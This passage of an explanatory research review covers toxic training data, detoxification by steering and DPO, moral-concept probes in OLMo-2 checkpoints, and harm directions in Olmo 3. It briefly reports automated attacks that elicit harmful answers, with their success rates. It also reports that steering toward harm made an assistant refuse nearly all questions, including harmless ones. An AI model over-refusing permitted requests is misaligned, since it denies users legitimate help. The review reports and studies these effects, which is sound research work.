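In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard (2025) trained a series of 1B models on varying amounts of toxic text. They expected more toxic text to make a model's output more toxic but also easier to correct.

Their argument starts from the idea that a language model represents more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in. Some concepts must then have overlapping directions. The researchers define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

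Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the product is the cosine similarity. Suppose the directions for toxicity and sport have a similarity of 0.6. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would then also push it 0.6 units away from sport. A less entangled direction would let a developer suppress toxicity with less damage to other abilities.

The researchers first used a very small model, with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, to test whether rare concepts are more entangled. With these numbers, at least one pattern must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more in any arrangement. The patterns came from three sources, and the researchers varied how much data one of them supplied. When that source was rare, its patterns were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the rest, about 0.8.

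If toxicity behaves like those patterns, a model trained on carefully filtered text should represent it poorly. Li and colleagues trained OLMo-1B models from scratch on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points while keeping the amount of C4 fixed, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each mixture twice with different random seeds.

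**Detection.** The models got steadily better at classifying ToxiGen statements as toxic or not as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose. The researchers also trained probes on individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Average probe accuracy was only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model with 25 percent toxic text than in the one with none. The researchers considered the increase in the number of highly accurate heads more important, because their steering method changes only the best 30.

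They also looked up the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About six were toxic in the model trained on C4 alone, and 11 in the model also trained on 4chan. This fits the argument, but the counts are small and depend on which tokens count as toxic.

Toxic training text did little harm to the models' general ability. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2 percent with no toxic text to 32.8 percent with a 20 percent share, then fell to 31.4 percent at 25 percent. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 51 or 52 percent.

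**Detoxification.** The researchers then measured how toxic the models' output was before and after several corrections. They used prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automated service, rated the output from 0 to 100. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent toxic text. The researchers also measured loss on ordinary web text. A rise in this loss means that the correction has damaged the model's general ability.

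| Correction | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% toxic: ToxiGen | 10% toxic: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% toxic: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
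| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. After every correction in the table, it was less toxic than the clean model with the same correction.

The 4chan model's advantage is less clear after accounting for loss. On ToxiGen, weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, and did much less damage. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model scored 14.3 under medium steering at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scored 13.3 under strong steering at a loss of 2.88. At these similar losses, toxic pretraining brought almost no advantage. The researchers trained their attention-head probes on ToxiGen text, which may help explain why steering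 worked better on that benchmark.

The steering that produced the lowest toxicity scores also made the model much worse at predicting text. Its loss rose to 3.23, which means that it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, compared with 14 before steering.

The DPO results are stronger evidence for keeping some toxic text. DPO barely improved the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts, but it lowered the 4chan model's score to 13.0 with only a slight increase in loss. The benefit was much smaller with SFT, so the effect depends heavily on the correction method.

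The benefit also depended on the share of toxic text in the training data. With steering, toxicity fell as the share rose to 10 percent, then increased at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. DPO worked best at 10 or 15 percent. Li and colleagues recommend finding the right share by experiment and describe 25 percent as deliberately excessive.

They also tested both models against an automated attack that searches for prompts likely to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80 percent of the time against each model. Under strong steering, it succeeded 46 percent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 percent against the 4chan model. With 200 prompts, that gap is about one and a half standard errors, too small to rule out chance.

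### Recognising toxicity and writing it

In the Harvard experiment, uncorrected models became better at recognising toxic statements but also wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan text in their training data grew, at least up to 20 percent. Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for predicting insults as much as for predicting any other text, so the abilities to recognise and produce toxic text tend to grow together.

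A model's ability to understand toxic text can be separated from its tendency to generate it by changing what the model is trained to produce. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, repeated the last 4 billion tokens of the original OLMo 1B run with some of the text replaced by Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. These documents made up about 5 percent of the text, but an automated classifier rated only 34 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the total, as definitely toxic.

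Researchers compared ordinary training on text containing toxic words with two variants. In the first, the model processes the toxic words but is not trained to predict them. If a comment contains an insult followed by "please stop, that's out of line", the model is trained to predict only the reply. It still has to use the insult as context, which encourages it to represent what the insult means. The second variant also penalises the model for giving a high probability to the words most likely to be toxic.

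With ordinary training, the model became better at recognising toxic comments, as measured by a probe, but produced much more toxic text. Both variants improved recognition even more without the increase in toxic output. The advantage remained after instruction tuning. However, penalising toxic words made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text.

The experiment also addresses a weakness in the Harvard design, where the models trained on more 4chan posts also trained on more informal text and more text overall. Either difference might have improved detection. Wang and colleagues trained a comparison model on only the non-toxic sentences from the same Reddit documents, and its recognition of toxicity did not improve. The toxic content itself therefore seems to matter, at least on Reddit.

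The model was trained on almost no toxic text until the last 4 billion tokens, yet a small amount at that point was enough to improve its recognition of toxicity. Developers may therefore not need to include toxic text throughout pretraining to get this benefit.

Making a model's output less toxic does not necessarily remove the underlying representation of toxicity. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tuned 1B models to be less toxic, then trained new probes on them, and these probes could still detect toxicity with high accuracy. The paper leaves open whether its main method removed toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the text.

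### How far the case for toxic text extends

All these experiments on toxic training text used small models. The Harvard models were also trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, about half a percent of the number used to pretrain the 1B OLMo-2. The argument about entanglement depends on a shortage of dimensions, which should be less severe in a larger model. A lightly filtered corpus may also contain enough toxic text for a larger model to represent toxicity well without more being added. The benefit of adding toxic text could therefore shrink with scale, but Li and colleagues tested only one size.

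The 10 percent figure is equally hard to apply to a commercial model. In the Harvard experiment, 10 percent was roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan text, but 10 percent of the 1B OLMo-2 run would be 400 billion. If the absolute amount matters rather than the share, the equivalent would be only 0.05 percent of the OLMo-2 run, and ordinary web text might already contain that much toxic text. The experiment can't show which one matters, because the amount and the share rose together.

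Toxicity also takes forms that one forum may not represent well. Testing on ToxiGen statements after training on 4chan posts is useful because the two differ in style, and the Reddit experiment adds a second source. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether their models were easier to steer or tune away from toxicity. The claim that toxic text improves recognition therefore has broader support than the claim that it makes later correction easier, which still depends on 4chan data.

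Suppressing toxic text during training can work well too. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and reduces their effect on the model. It cut toxicity up to tenfold compared with untreated models, and up to threefold compared with methods such as DPO. The Harvard result concerns how well a model responds to correction after it has learned from toxic text, so the two findings do not directly conflict. But *IF-GUIDE* shows that developers have other ways to get low toxicity without first making the base model worse.

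That matters most for models with public weights. The uncorrected 4chan model writes more toxic text than its clean counterpart, and people who download it see the advantage only if they apply a correction. A company that controls access to its model can make sure every user gets the corrected version.

The case for keeping toxic text doesn't apply to all harmful material. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, cites the Harvard result as support for letting models learn from negative examples. But it says filtering still has a role in removing technical subjects that a model should not know, and perhaps also especially harmful examples of AI behaviour.

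## Moral words and moral meaning in the early OLMo-2 checkpoints

The Amber study left open whether its probes detected toxicity or only toxic vocabulary. In June 2026, Reblitz-Richardson took up the same problem for morality. He used 37 checkpoints from a repeat of the start of the 1B OLMo-2 run. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, from step 0 to step 36,000, which let him follow early training in unusual detail. They cover about 76 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the model's pretraining.

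He uses pairs of nearly identical sentences. "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" differ in one word, and that word alone is enough to tell which action is wrong. Another pair is "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" and "She lied to her parents to humiliate her younger brother". Both describe a lie, so the moral difference depends on its purpose.

The 240 pairs with a one-word moral contrast cover six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, from a psychological account called Moral Foundations Theory. According to Reblitz-Richardson's August 2026 follow-up, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, the language model Claude generated the candidate pairs from handwritten examples. Reblitz-Richardson put together the 200 context-dependent pairs by hand and left out 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder". For comparison,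 he used 210 pairs that differ in sentiment and 210 in which one sentence is ungrammatical.

At every checkpoint, he averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens and trained a separate probe on each of the model's 16 layers. The table shows when the probes reached about 70 percent accuracy on each distinction, and the level at which accuracy settled. The last column shows how well a simple classifier did when given only which words each sentence contained.

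| Distinction | Example | Onset | Tokens at onset | Plateau | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | She betrayed / greeted the woman | Step 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | excellent / terrible food | Step 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning in context | lied to protect / humiliate her brother | About step 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 77% | 63% |
| Syntax | handed the finished / finished the report | Step 6,000 | 12.6 billion | 77% | 59% |

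The onsets follow the last column exactly, with probes succeeding earlier when the words alone better predict the label. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and doesn't treat the order as proof that models learn moral meaning later than moral words. The moral-word probe has the earliest onset and also the smallest gain over the word classifier, at 10 points. Step 1,000 is therefore best read as when the model's activations separate moral vocabulary from neutral vocabulary.

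In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) makes the general case for such comparisons. A probe score means little unless we know how much the input text alone gives away (the floor) and how much anyone could predict from the full input (the ceiling). Garg applied such a floor to four influential probing studies of language models. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.

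The contextual onset also varied, from step 4,000 to step 7,000, when Reblitz-Richardson repeated that test with four random splits of the pairs into training and test sets. With at least one split, moral meaning in context therefore appears after syntax. He didn't repeat the other three tests this way, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain. The gap between moral words and contextual meaning is more certain, since it is 3,000 steps even with the earliest contextual onset.

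He describes the moral-word transition as a jump from chance to plateau within one 1,000-step interval. His averages rise more gradually, from 59 percent at step 0, when the model has random weights, to 73 percent at step 1,000 and 94 percent at step 4,000.

The shared plateau of 77 percent also has two possible explanations. A 1B model may represent these distinctions less clearly, or the method may cause the plateau, because averaging activations over a whole sentence discards much of the information about word order. Running the contextual test on larger models would help to separate the two explanations, but Reblitz-Richardson had not yet run it on the 7B Olmo 3.

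### Training on three sentence types and testing on a fourth

The better evidence for contextual meaning comes from a different test. The 200 contextual pairs fall into four types of 50 pairs each:

| Type | What changes | Example | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Why someone acts | lied to protect / humiliate a brother | 64% |
| Target | Who is affected | gave the last bread to a hungry / wealthy stranger | 59% |
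| Consequence | What follows | kept a secret to keep a sister safe / hurt | 61% |
| Role reversal | Someone's role or situation | took a gift to free an innocent / guilty prisoner | 57% |

Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three of the four types and tested it on the fourth. A probe that had only memorised "protect" and "humiliate" should fail on sentences about hungry and wealthy strangers, because the types share almost none of the words that decide the answer.

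In the finished 1B model, the probe was right 84.8 percent of the time on the type left out of its training, ranging from 80 to 91 percent across the four types. This is nearly as good as its 85.8 percent on new pairs of the types it was trained on. The classifier that used only words fell to 59.8 percent in the same test.

Across the early checkpoints, accuracy on the unseen type rose from 55 percent to 67 percent at step 2,000 and 78 percent at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 82 percent by step 9,000, or 19 billion tokens. The clearest signal settled in the middle of the network, between layers 8 and 10. But the one-word moral contrast is already readable at the first layer of the finished model, where the network has done little to combine words.

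By this measure, the model passed 70 percent at step 3,000 rather than step 5,000. The measured onset depends on the test as well as the model, so a difference of one or two thousand steps between concepts shouldn't be given much weight.

The transfer result rules out a probe that recognises only particular words, but it is weaker evidence that the probe detects moral meaning from context. A word classifier treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, but a language model represents them as similar, so a probe could learn that pleasant words tend to go with the moral sentence. Such a probe would do well on an unseen type without combining the meanings of words, because even words milder than "murder", such as "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty", are unpleasant. Pairs like "hungry" and "wealthy" are harder to explain this way, because the less pleasant word belongs to the kinder act. Comparing the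 probe with the model's representations of the deciding words in isolation would show how much the context adds.

In his August paper, Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of the six kinds of moral concern. The probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, against 0.013 for six non-moral concepts tested in the same way. The moral directions clearly share something, but he acknowledges that he had no control to show whether it is moral content or just emotional charge.

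In the latest version of the June paper, Reblitz-Richardson describes three standard checks for probing studies and says he did not run them. The first holds out every pair that contains a given word, the second tests the probe on paraphrases, and the third breaks the link between the label and surface features such as sentence length. He argues that the transfer test covers the first and third, and he leaves paraphrases to future work. This is a reasonable defence of the contextual result, but it does not apply to the onset at step 1,000, which was measured on other sentences that no transfer test covers.

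### Fragility

Average accuracy on the moral-word pairs reached 94 percent by step 4,000 and barely changed over the remaining 32,000 steps. Accuracy therefore can't show whether the underlying representation kept changing after step 4,000.

Reblitz-Richardson's answer is to damage the activations on purpose. He trains a probe on clean activations, adds random noise to the test activations, and raises the noise until the probe fails. For each layer he reports the critical noise

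σ* = the smallest σ in {0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10} at which accuracy falls below 60%

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A layer with a low critical noise is fragile. A layer that never fails gets a score of 10.

For a small example, suppose a probe reads one number from each sentence and calls the sentence moral if the number is above zero. In layer A, moral sentences give +2 and neutral ones −2. In layer B they give +0.5 and −0.5. Both probes are perfect on clean activations. With noise, their accuracy becomes:

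| Noise (σ) | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 95% |
| 1 | 98% | 69% |
| 3 | 75% | 57% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% |

Layer A has a critical noise of 10 and layer B has a critical noise of 3, so critical noise shows a difference that accuracy does not. But it is a coarse measure, because a layer with values of +1 and −1 would also score 10, as would one with values of +20 and −20, which noise of this size hardly affects.

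In the OLMo-2 checkpoints, critical noise kept moving after accuracy had levelled off, and it moved differently by layer:

| Step | Average accuracy | Average critical noise | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0.77 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 7.81 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 94% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 94% | 7.90 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10 |
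| 20,000 | 95% | 7.40 | 2.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 36,000 | 95% | 6.12 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10 |

The rise in the first rows partly reflects the rise in accuracy, because a probe with accuracy below 60 percent before any noise is added automatically gets the lowest score. The later rows looked like the real finding, because early layers seemed to become more brittle while late layers stayed robust.

### Activation size explains most of the pattern

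The latest version of the paper withdraws much of that interpretation. Activations in the late layers are about eight times as large as in the early ones, so the same noise disturbs an early layer far more. The example above has the same flaw. If a later layer multiplied layer B's activations by four, the values would become +2 and −2 and the critical noise would rise from 3 to 10, although the layer would hold the same information.

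When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the typical size of each layer's activations, the late layers' advantage over the early layers shrank from 7–15 times to about 2 times. The decline after step 4,000 also flattened. Most of what the raw measure showed during the long plateau was therefore a change in activation size.

Critical noise also fell for the contextual pairs, from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, averaged over the four splits. Reblitz-Richardson considered whether the representation grew more brittle because ordinary text did little to reinforce it, or whether a probe that starts at 77 percent has less room to fall before it drops below 60. Scaling the noise flattened this decline too, so little of it remains to be explained.

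In the August paper, scaling the noise also shrank other differences. Raw critical noise was about 2.3 times as high in OLMo-2 as in OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through only some of its components. With scaled noise, the ratio was about 1.2. Probes for single moral concerns had also seemed more robust to noise than probes for moral dilemmas, but that difference nearly vanished. However, the scaled scores were at or near the maximum of 10, so the scaled measure could have hidden real differences.

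Cosine similarity avoids the problem of scale. Across the same 37 checkpoints, the average similarity between the six moral directions rose from 0.06 at step 0 to 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000, so the six moral concerns became slightly more distinct while accuracy stayed flat. This change is modest and needed careful handling, because an earlier run without fixed random seeds had produced false spikes at every fifth checkpoint. Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tracks moral directions through the post-training of Olmo 3, where they rotated once and then stayed stable.

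Reblitz-Richardson is the sole author of all these papers. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), he applies the same scrutiny to his June claim about layers and lists replication outside his research programme as future work. The original experiments took about six hours on one laptop, and he has released the code and sentence pairs, so another group could easily repeat them.

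### The check on Olmo 3 7B

Reblitz-Richardson also measured fragility at five checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3. Average critical noise rose from 2.68 at step 0 to 5.14 at step 353,000, then stayed near 5.3 until the end of pretraining, when it was about 2 in the early layers, 6 in the middle layers and 10 in the late layers.

He presents this as a reproduction of the 1B result, but it reproduces only the difference between layers, which raw noise exaggerates. The 7B scores show no long decline, but they could not have shown one like the 1B model's, because the second 7B checkpoint comes after about 1.5 trillion tokens and the 1B series ends at 76 billion. The five checkpoints suggest that raw fragility on this test changes little over the last three quarters of pretraining.

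### Same accuracy, different fragility

The remaining experiment compared the effects of different training text. Reblitz-Richardson started from the 1B checkpoint at step 1,000, when the moral-word probe was still improving, and fine-tuned it separately on three small collections:

- fables and fairy tales from Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen (247,000 tokens);
- flat moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", produced from templates (500,000 tokens);
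- writing by Darwin, as a non-moral control (420,000 tokens).

He used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, or about 2 million tokens, which amounted to roughly eight passes through the tales and four through the moral statements.

| Training text | Best-layer accuracy | Average critical noise | Fragile layers |
|---|---|---|---|
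| Tales | 74% | 7.38 | 6 of 16 |
| Moral statements | 75% | 5.63 | 10 of 16 |
| Darwin | 75% | 6.94 | 7 of 16 |

The three kinds of text did equally well on accuracy, but the moral statements did worst on fragility. The model had nearly memorised these statements, since its loss on them fell from 5.5 to 1.0 but barely fell on the other two collections. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that memorising templates leaves the model with narrow features that break under slight noise, whereas stories present moral content in varied settings. If he is right, developers who want to teach a model moral distinctions early would do better to use stories than lists of rules, and ordinary probing would not reveal the difference.

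He maintains that the scale problem does not undermine this result, because it compares the same layer across the three models. The coarse noise scale is a bigger worry. The three averages exactly match what we would see if every fragile layer scored 3 and every other layer scored 10. In that case, the moral statements differ from Darwin only by three layers moving down one step on the noise scale, and the tales differ from Darwin by a single layer. The paper reports one run for each collection, with no fixed random seed for the probes. In the August paper, Reblitz-Richardson averaged over ten draws of noise because a single draw had made the scores of individual layers unstable. Here, shifts in only three or four layers separate the moral statements from the other texts.

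## Categories of harm in the Olmo 3 checkpoints

Reblitz-Richardson's five Olmo 3 checkpoints were too far apart to show when a change happened. In 2026, Maruyama and Pace published a study of the same 7B model on the online forum LessWrong. They used 39 checkpoints: 28 from pretraining, seven from midtraining and the long-text stage that follows it, the finished base model, and the three post-trained models. They describe the study as exploratory.

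The pretraining checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at first, then 10,000, then 100,000. One step is about 4.2 million tokens, so step 100,000 is at about 420 billion tokens, or 7 percent of pretraining. The last checkpoint is at step 900,000, so the study has none from the final 36 percent of pretraining.

The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a public dataset that sorts them by type. Maruyama and Pace used the seven most common categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, they used 1,000 prompts to build a direction and about 150 to test it. A "general harm" set contained equal numbers of prompts from all seven. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions such as requests for health tips.

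The direction at each checkpoint is the harmful prompts' average activations at layer 15 minus the harmless prompts' average. A new prompt's score is how far its activations point along that direction. Layer 15 was used for every checkpoint because it gave the highest AUROC in the finished assistant, but an earlier checkpoint might represent harm more clearly at another layer.

### High scores from an untrained model

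In an earlier draft, Maruyama and Pace reported an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher at step 0, and it stayed near the maximum for the rest of training. The AUROC at step 0 should be about 0.5, because the model has learned nothing by then.

An untrained model can produce such a score because it still turns the same word into the same numbers each time. Suppose that it happens to give "steal" the activations (3, 1) and "recipe" (−1, 2), and that all other words average out to zero. If half the harmful prompts contain "steal" and half the harmless ones contain "recipe", the two averages are (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and the direction is (2, −0.5). A new prompt containing "steal" then scores

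3 × 2 + 1 × (−0.5) = 5.5

A prompt with "recipe" scores −3, and one with neither word scores 0. If the test prompts use these words as often as the training prompts did, the AUROC is 0.875 (counting ties as half). A question about how to steal second base in baseball would also score 5.5.

This problem predates the use of large language models as assistants. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) tested probes by giving words arbitrary labels. A nonlinear probe learned these labels with 92.8 percent accuracy, close to its 97.3 percent on parts of speech. A linear probe reached only 71.2 percent on the arbitrary labels, which is one reason to prefer simple probes. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes on untrained models did about as well as probes on the input word vectors alone, so the untrained layers added almost nothing.

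The size of the effect depends on the task. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) reports considerably lower accuracy on an untrained model than on a trained one. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), three models scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on a search for meaningful features before training, and between 0.76 and 0.84 after it. By comparison, 0.9 is very high for a model with random weights, which suggests that BeaverTails and Alpaca are easy to tell apart by their wording.

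Maruyama and Pace also rebuilt the general direction 20 times with randomly swapped labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, but at later checkpoints individual runs scored far above or below that. A trained model's activations are so structured that a chance imbalance between two random groups can line up with a real difference between prompts. This check cannot distinguish a direction that tracks harm from one that tracks particular words, because swapping the labels breaks their link with both.

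### Changing the test prompts

To find out what the directions were picking up, Maruyama and Pace kept the training prompts and changed the test:

| Harmful test prompts | Harmless test prompts | AUROC early in training | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Alpaca | About 0.9 or higher | Flat, near the maximum |
| BeaverTails in different words | Alpaca in different words | 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories; near the maximum for violence and privacy | Sharp jumps, high after SFT |
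| MaliciousInstruct, another dataset | Several other datasets | Still high at some checkpoints | Uneven |
| AdvBench and HarmBench | The same prompts with the harmful content replaced | Near chance in the untrained model | Closest to a steady rise |
| AdvBench and HarmBench | The replaced prompts, also rephrased | High again | Uneven |

In the second test, a language model rewrote the prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. This lowered many of the early scores, so shared words had caused part of the original result. But violence and privacy still scored near the maximum at step 0, before Olmo 3 had learned which words have similar meanings. Something other than the original vocabulary must have been separating the groups.

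Sentence form is a likely cue, because Alpaca contains many commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", and rewording a command usually leaves it a command. The rewriting may also have introduced a new cue, because Maruyama and Pace asked for the same average length and punctuation as the training set in their instructions for harmful prompts but not in those for harmless prompts.

Using other datasets removed the direct overlap with the training prompts, but collections of harmful requests still tend to differ from collections of ordinary ones in phrasing and format. A direction built on BeaverTails and Alpaca can use those same differences to separate harmful from ordinary requests in other datasets.

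The matched prompts came from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, a request for instructions on making a bomb became a request for instructions on making bread. Because the harmful and harmless versions had the same form, a direction that tracked only form would score them alike. This is why only the matched test gave a plausible learning curve. When Maruyama and Pace used harmless versions that GPT-4o had also rephrased, the two groups again differed in form and the high early scores returned.

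Wang and colleagues had already found the same weakness in finished models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of the harmless twins as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the twins, the share rose to between 83 and 100 percent.

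When asked directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96 percent of them correctly in every dataset tested. A probe's failure on matched prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a concept of harm, because the probe may have missed it.

### How much the matched test can date

Even on the matched test, the earlier draft puts the untrained model's AUROC at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and 0.7 is well above chance. The twins still differ in the words that make one of them harmful, and some of those words probably occur in the BeaverTails training prompts. Part of the later rise could also come from the model learning which words are similar rather than understanding whole requests, as with the moral sentences in OLMo-2.

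A harder test would use the same alarming words in both harmful and harmless prompts. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, pairs questions such as how to kill a person with ones such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest on four finished base models. His probes beat the best classifier that saw only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC, so base models represent something about harm beyond vocabulary before any safety training. On a second set of prompts, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. Maruyama and Pace did not run XSTest on their checkpoints, so it is unclear when in pretraining this ability appears.

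The matched prompts also cover harm in general. Maruyama and Pace tested all their category directions on the same AdvBench and HarmBench prompts because they had no matched set for each category. They can't say whether the model learned about financial crime before hate speech, and they set no threshold for deciding when it had learned about either.

For comparison, they built a truthfulness direction from statements about cities. Its AUROC started well below the maximum and rose during pretraining, even without a matched test. They think differences between the datasets explain this better than any difference between truth and harm. That seems right, since the city dataset probably offers fewer shortcuts.

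### How the categories relate

Maruyama and Pace next compared the category directions with each other and found that they never merged into a single direction. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster throughout training. Discrimination and hate speech were less closely related to that cluster, and privacy was the clear outlier.

Some of their similarity is a product of the method. If *h₁* and *h₂* are the average activations for two categories and *s* is the harmless average, the directions are

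d₁ = h₁ − s and d₂ = h₂ − s

Both *d₁* and *d₂* contain −*s*, so their cosine similarity would be 0.5 even if the three averages were unrelated vectors of equal length. A positive similarity between categories is therefore weak evidence that the model has a shared concept of harm. The differences between categories are more informative because all categories use the same harmless prompts.

But those differences were partly visible at step 0, when privacy was already separate from the other categories. In an untrained model, they can only come from the prompts. For example, questions about someone's home address use different words from questions about weapons. Training then changed the pattern, mostly before step 100,000, with only small refinements afterward. Maruyama and Pace published these pairwise comparisons for only six checkpoints, the first two at steps 0 and 100,000, so the change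 may have come much earlier than step 100,000. In a separate comparison that used every checkpoint, each category's similarity to general harm changed sharply by about step 1,000 and then stayed almost level for the rest of pretraining.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) describe a much simpler structure in a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams, and found that one direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the variation in nearly every layer. However, they used only ten prompts per kind of harm and ten Alpaca prompts as the harmless group, so the dominant direction may largely describe how those Alpaca prompts differ from everything else. The words that scored highest for weapons included "Halifax" and "spokesman", and average accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent on other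 datasets.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) also found the harm signal concentrated along one direction in finished models. A new classifier fitted after that direction was removed still scored 0.78 on average in one version of the test. A strong shared direction can evidently coexist with other information about harm, which is compatible with the pattern in Olmo 3.

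### When the directions moved

The general harm direction also changed during training. Neighbouring checkpoints had similar directions, and the checkpoints formed three groups: early to middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the finished base model, and post-training. The largest single shift came between the base model and the SFT model, and it largely remained through DPO and reinforcement learning. Privacy and hate speech also moved somewhat closer to general harm between the base and SFT models. Maruyama and Pace don't know how many training steps separate these two models, and they caution that a large number of steps could partly explain the shift.

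They then tested whether a direction from one checkpoint could sort prompts at another. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked on checkpoints throughout pretraining but poorly on the post-trained models. Directions from about step 80,000 (335 billion tokens) onward worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and the post-trained models. Directions from the post-trained models also worked on pretraining checkpoints as early as about step 80,000.

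Maruyama and Pace infer that post-training does not create the final direction from scratch. That is plausible, but they measured transfer with the original BeaverTails and Alpaca test, which even the untrained model passed. The direction that became stable at step 80,000 could represent the difference in style between those two datasets.

### Steering the finished assistant

Steering offers evidence that doesn't depend on AUROC. Maruyama and Pace took directions from six checkpoints and added them to the finished assistant's activations while it answered a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions. A language model classified each answer as a refusal, a normal answer or incoherent text. Without steering, the assistant refused about 31 percent of the questions.

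The directions from the earliest checkpoints often broke the model's output. Maruyama and Pace first blamed the directions' large size, but scaling them to the size of the assistant's activations still produced no reliable effect on refusal. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had modest, predictable effects at low strengths. Those from the post-trained models worked much better, and adding even a small amount of one could greatly increase refusals.

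The experiment tests whether a direction from an early checkpoint still works in the finished model. The early directions may have failed because the concept of harm moved to a different direction later in training, so their failure does not show that the early model lacked the concept. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the finished Olmo 3 with directions for character traits from checkpoints much earlier than step 100,000, so that step is not a general limit.

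Steering towards "harmful" sometimes raised the refusal rate to nearly 100 percent, so the assistant was also declining harmless questions. Steering the other way lowered refusals only modestly. Maruyama and Pace suggest that perceived harm is one of several things that lead to a refusal, so adding it is enough to trigger one, but removing it leaves the others in place. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports the distinction between perceived harm and refusal. In that study, steering along a harmfulness direction could make models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along a separate refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgement of harm.

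Some asymmetry is also to be expected because refusals started at 31 percent, so they could rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. Like Qian and colleagues, Maruyama and Pace report no comparison with random directions of the same size, so disturbing the assistant in any direction may account for some of the extra refusals.

### Learning about harm, or general change

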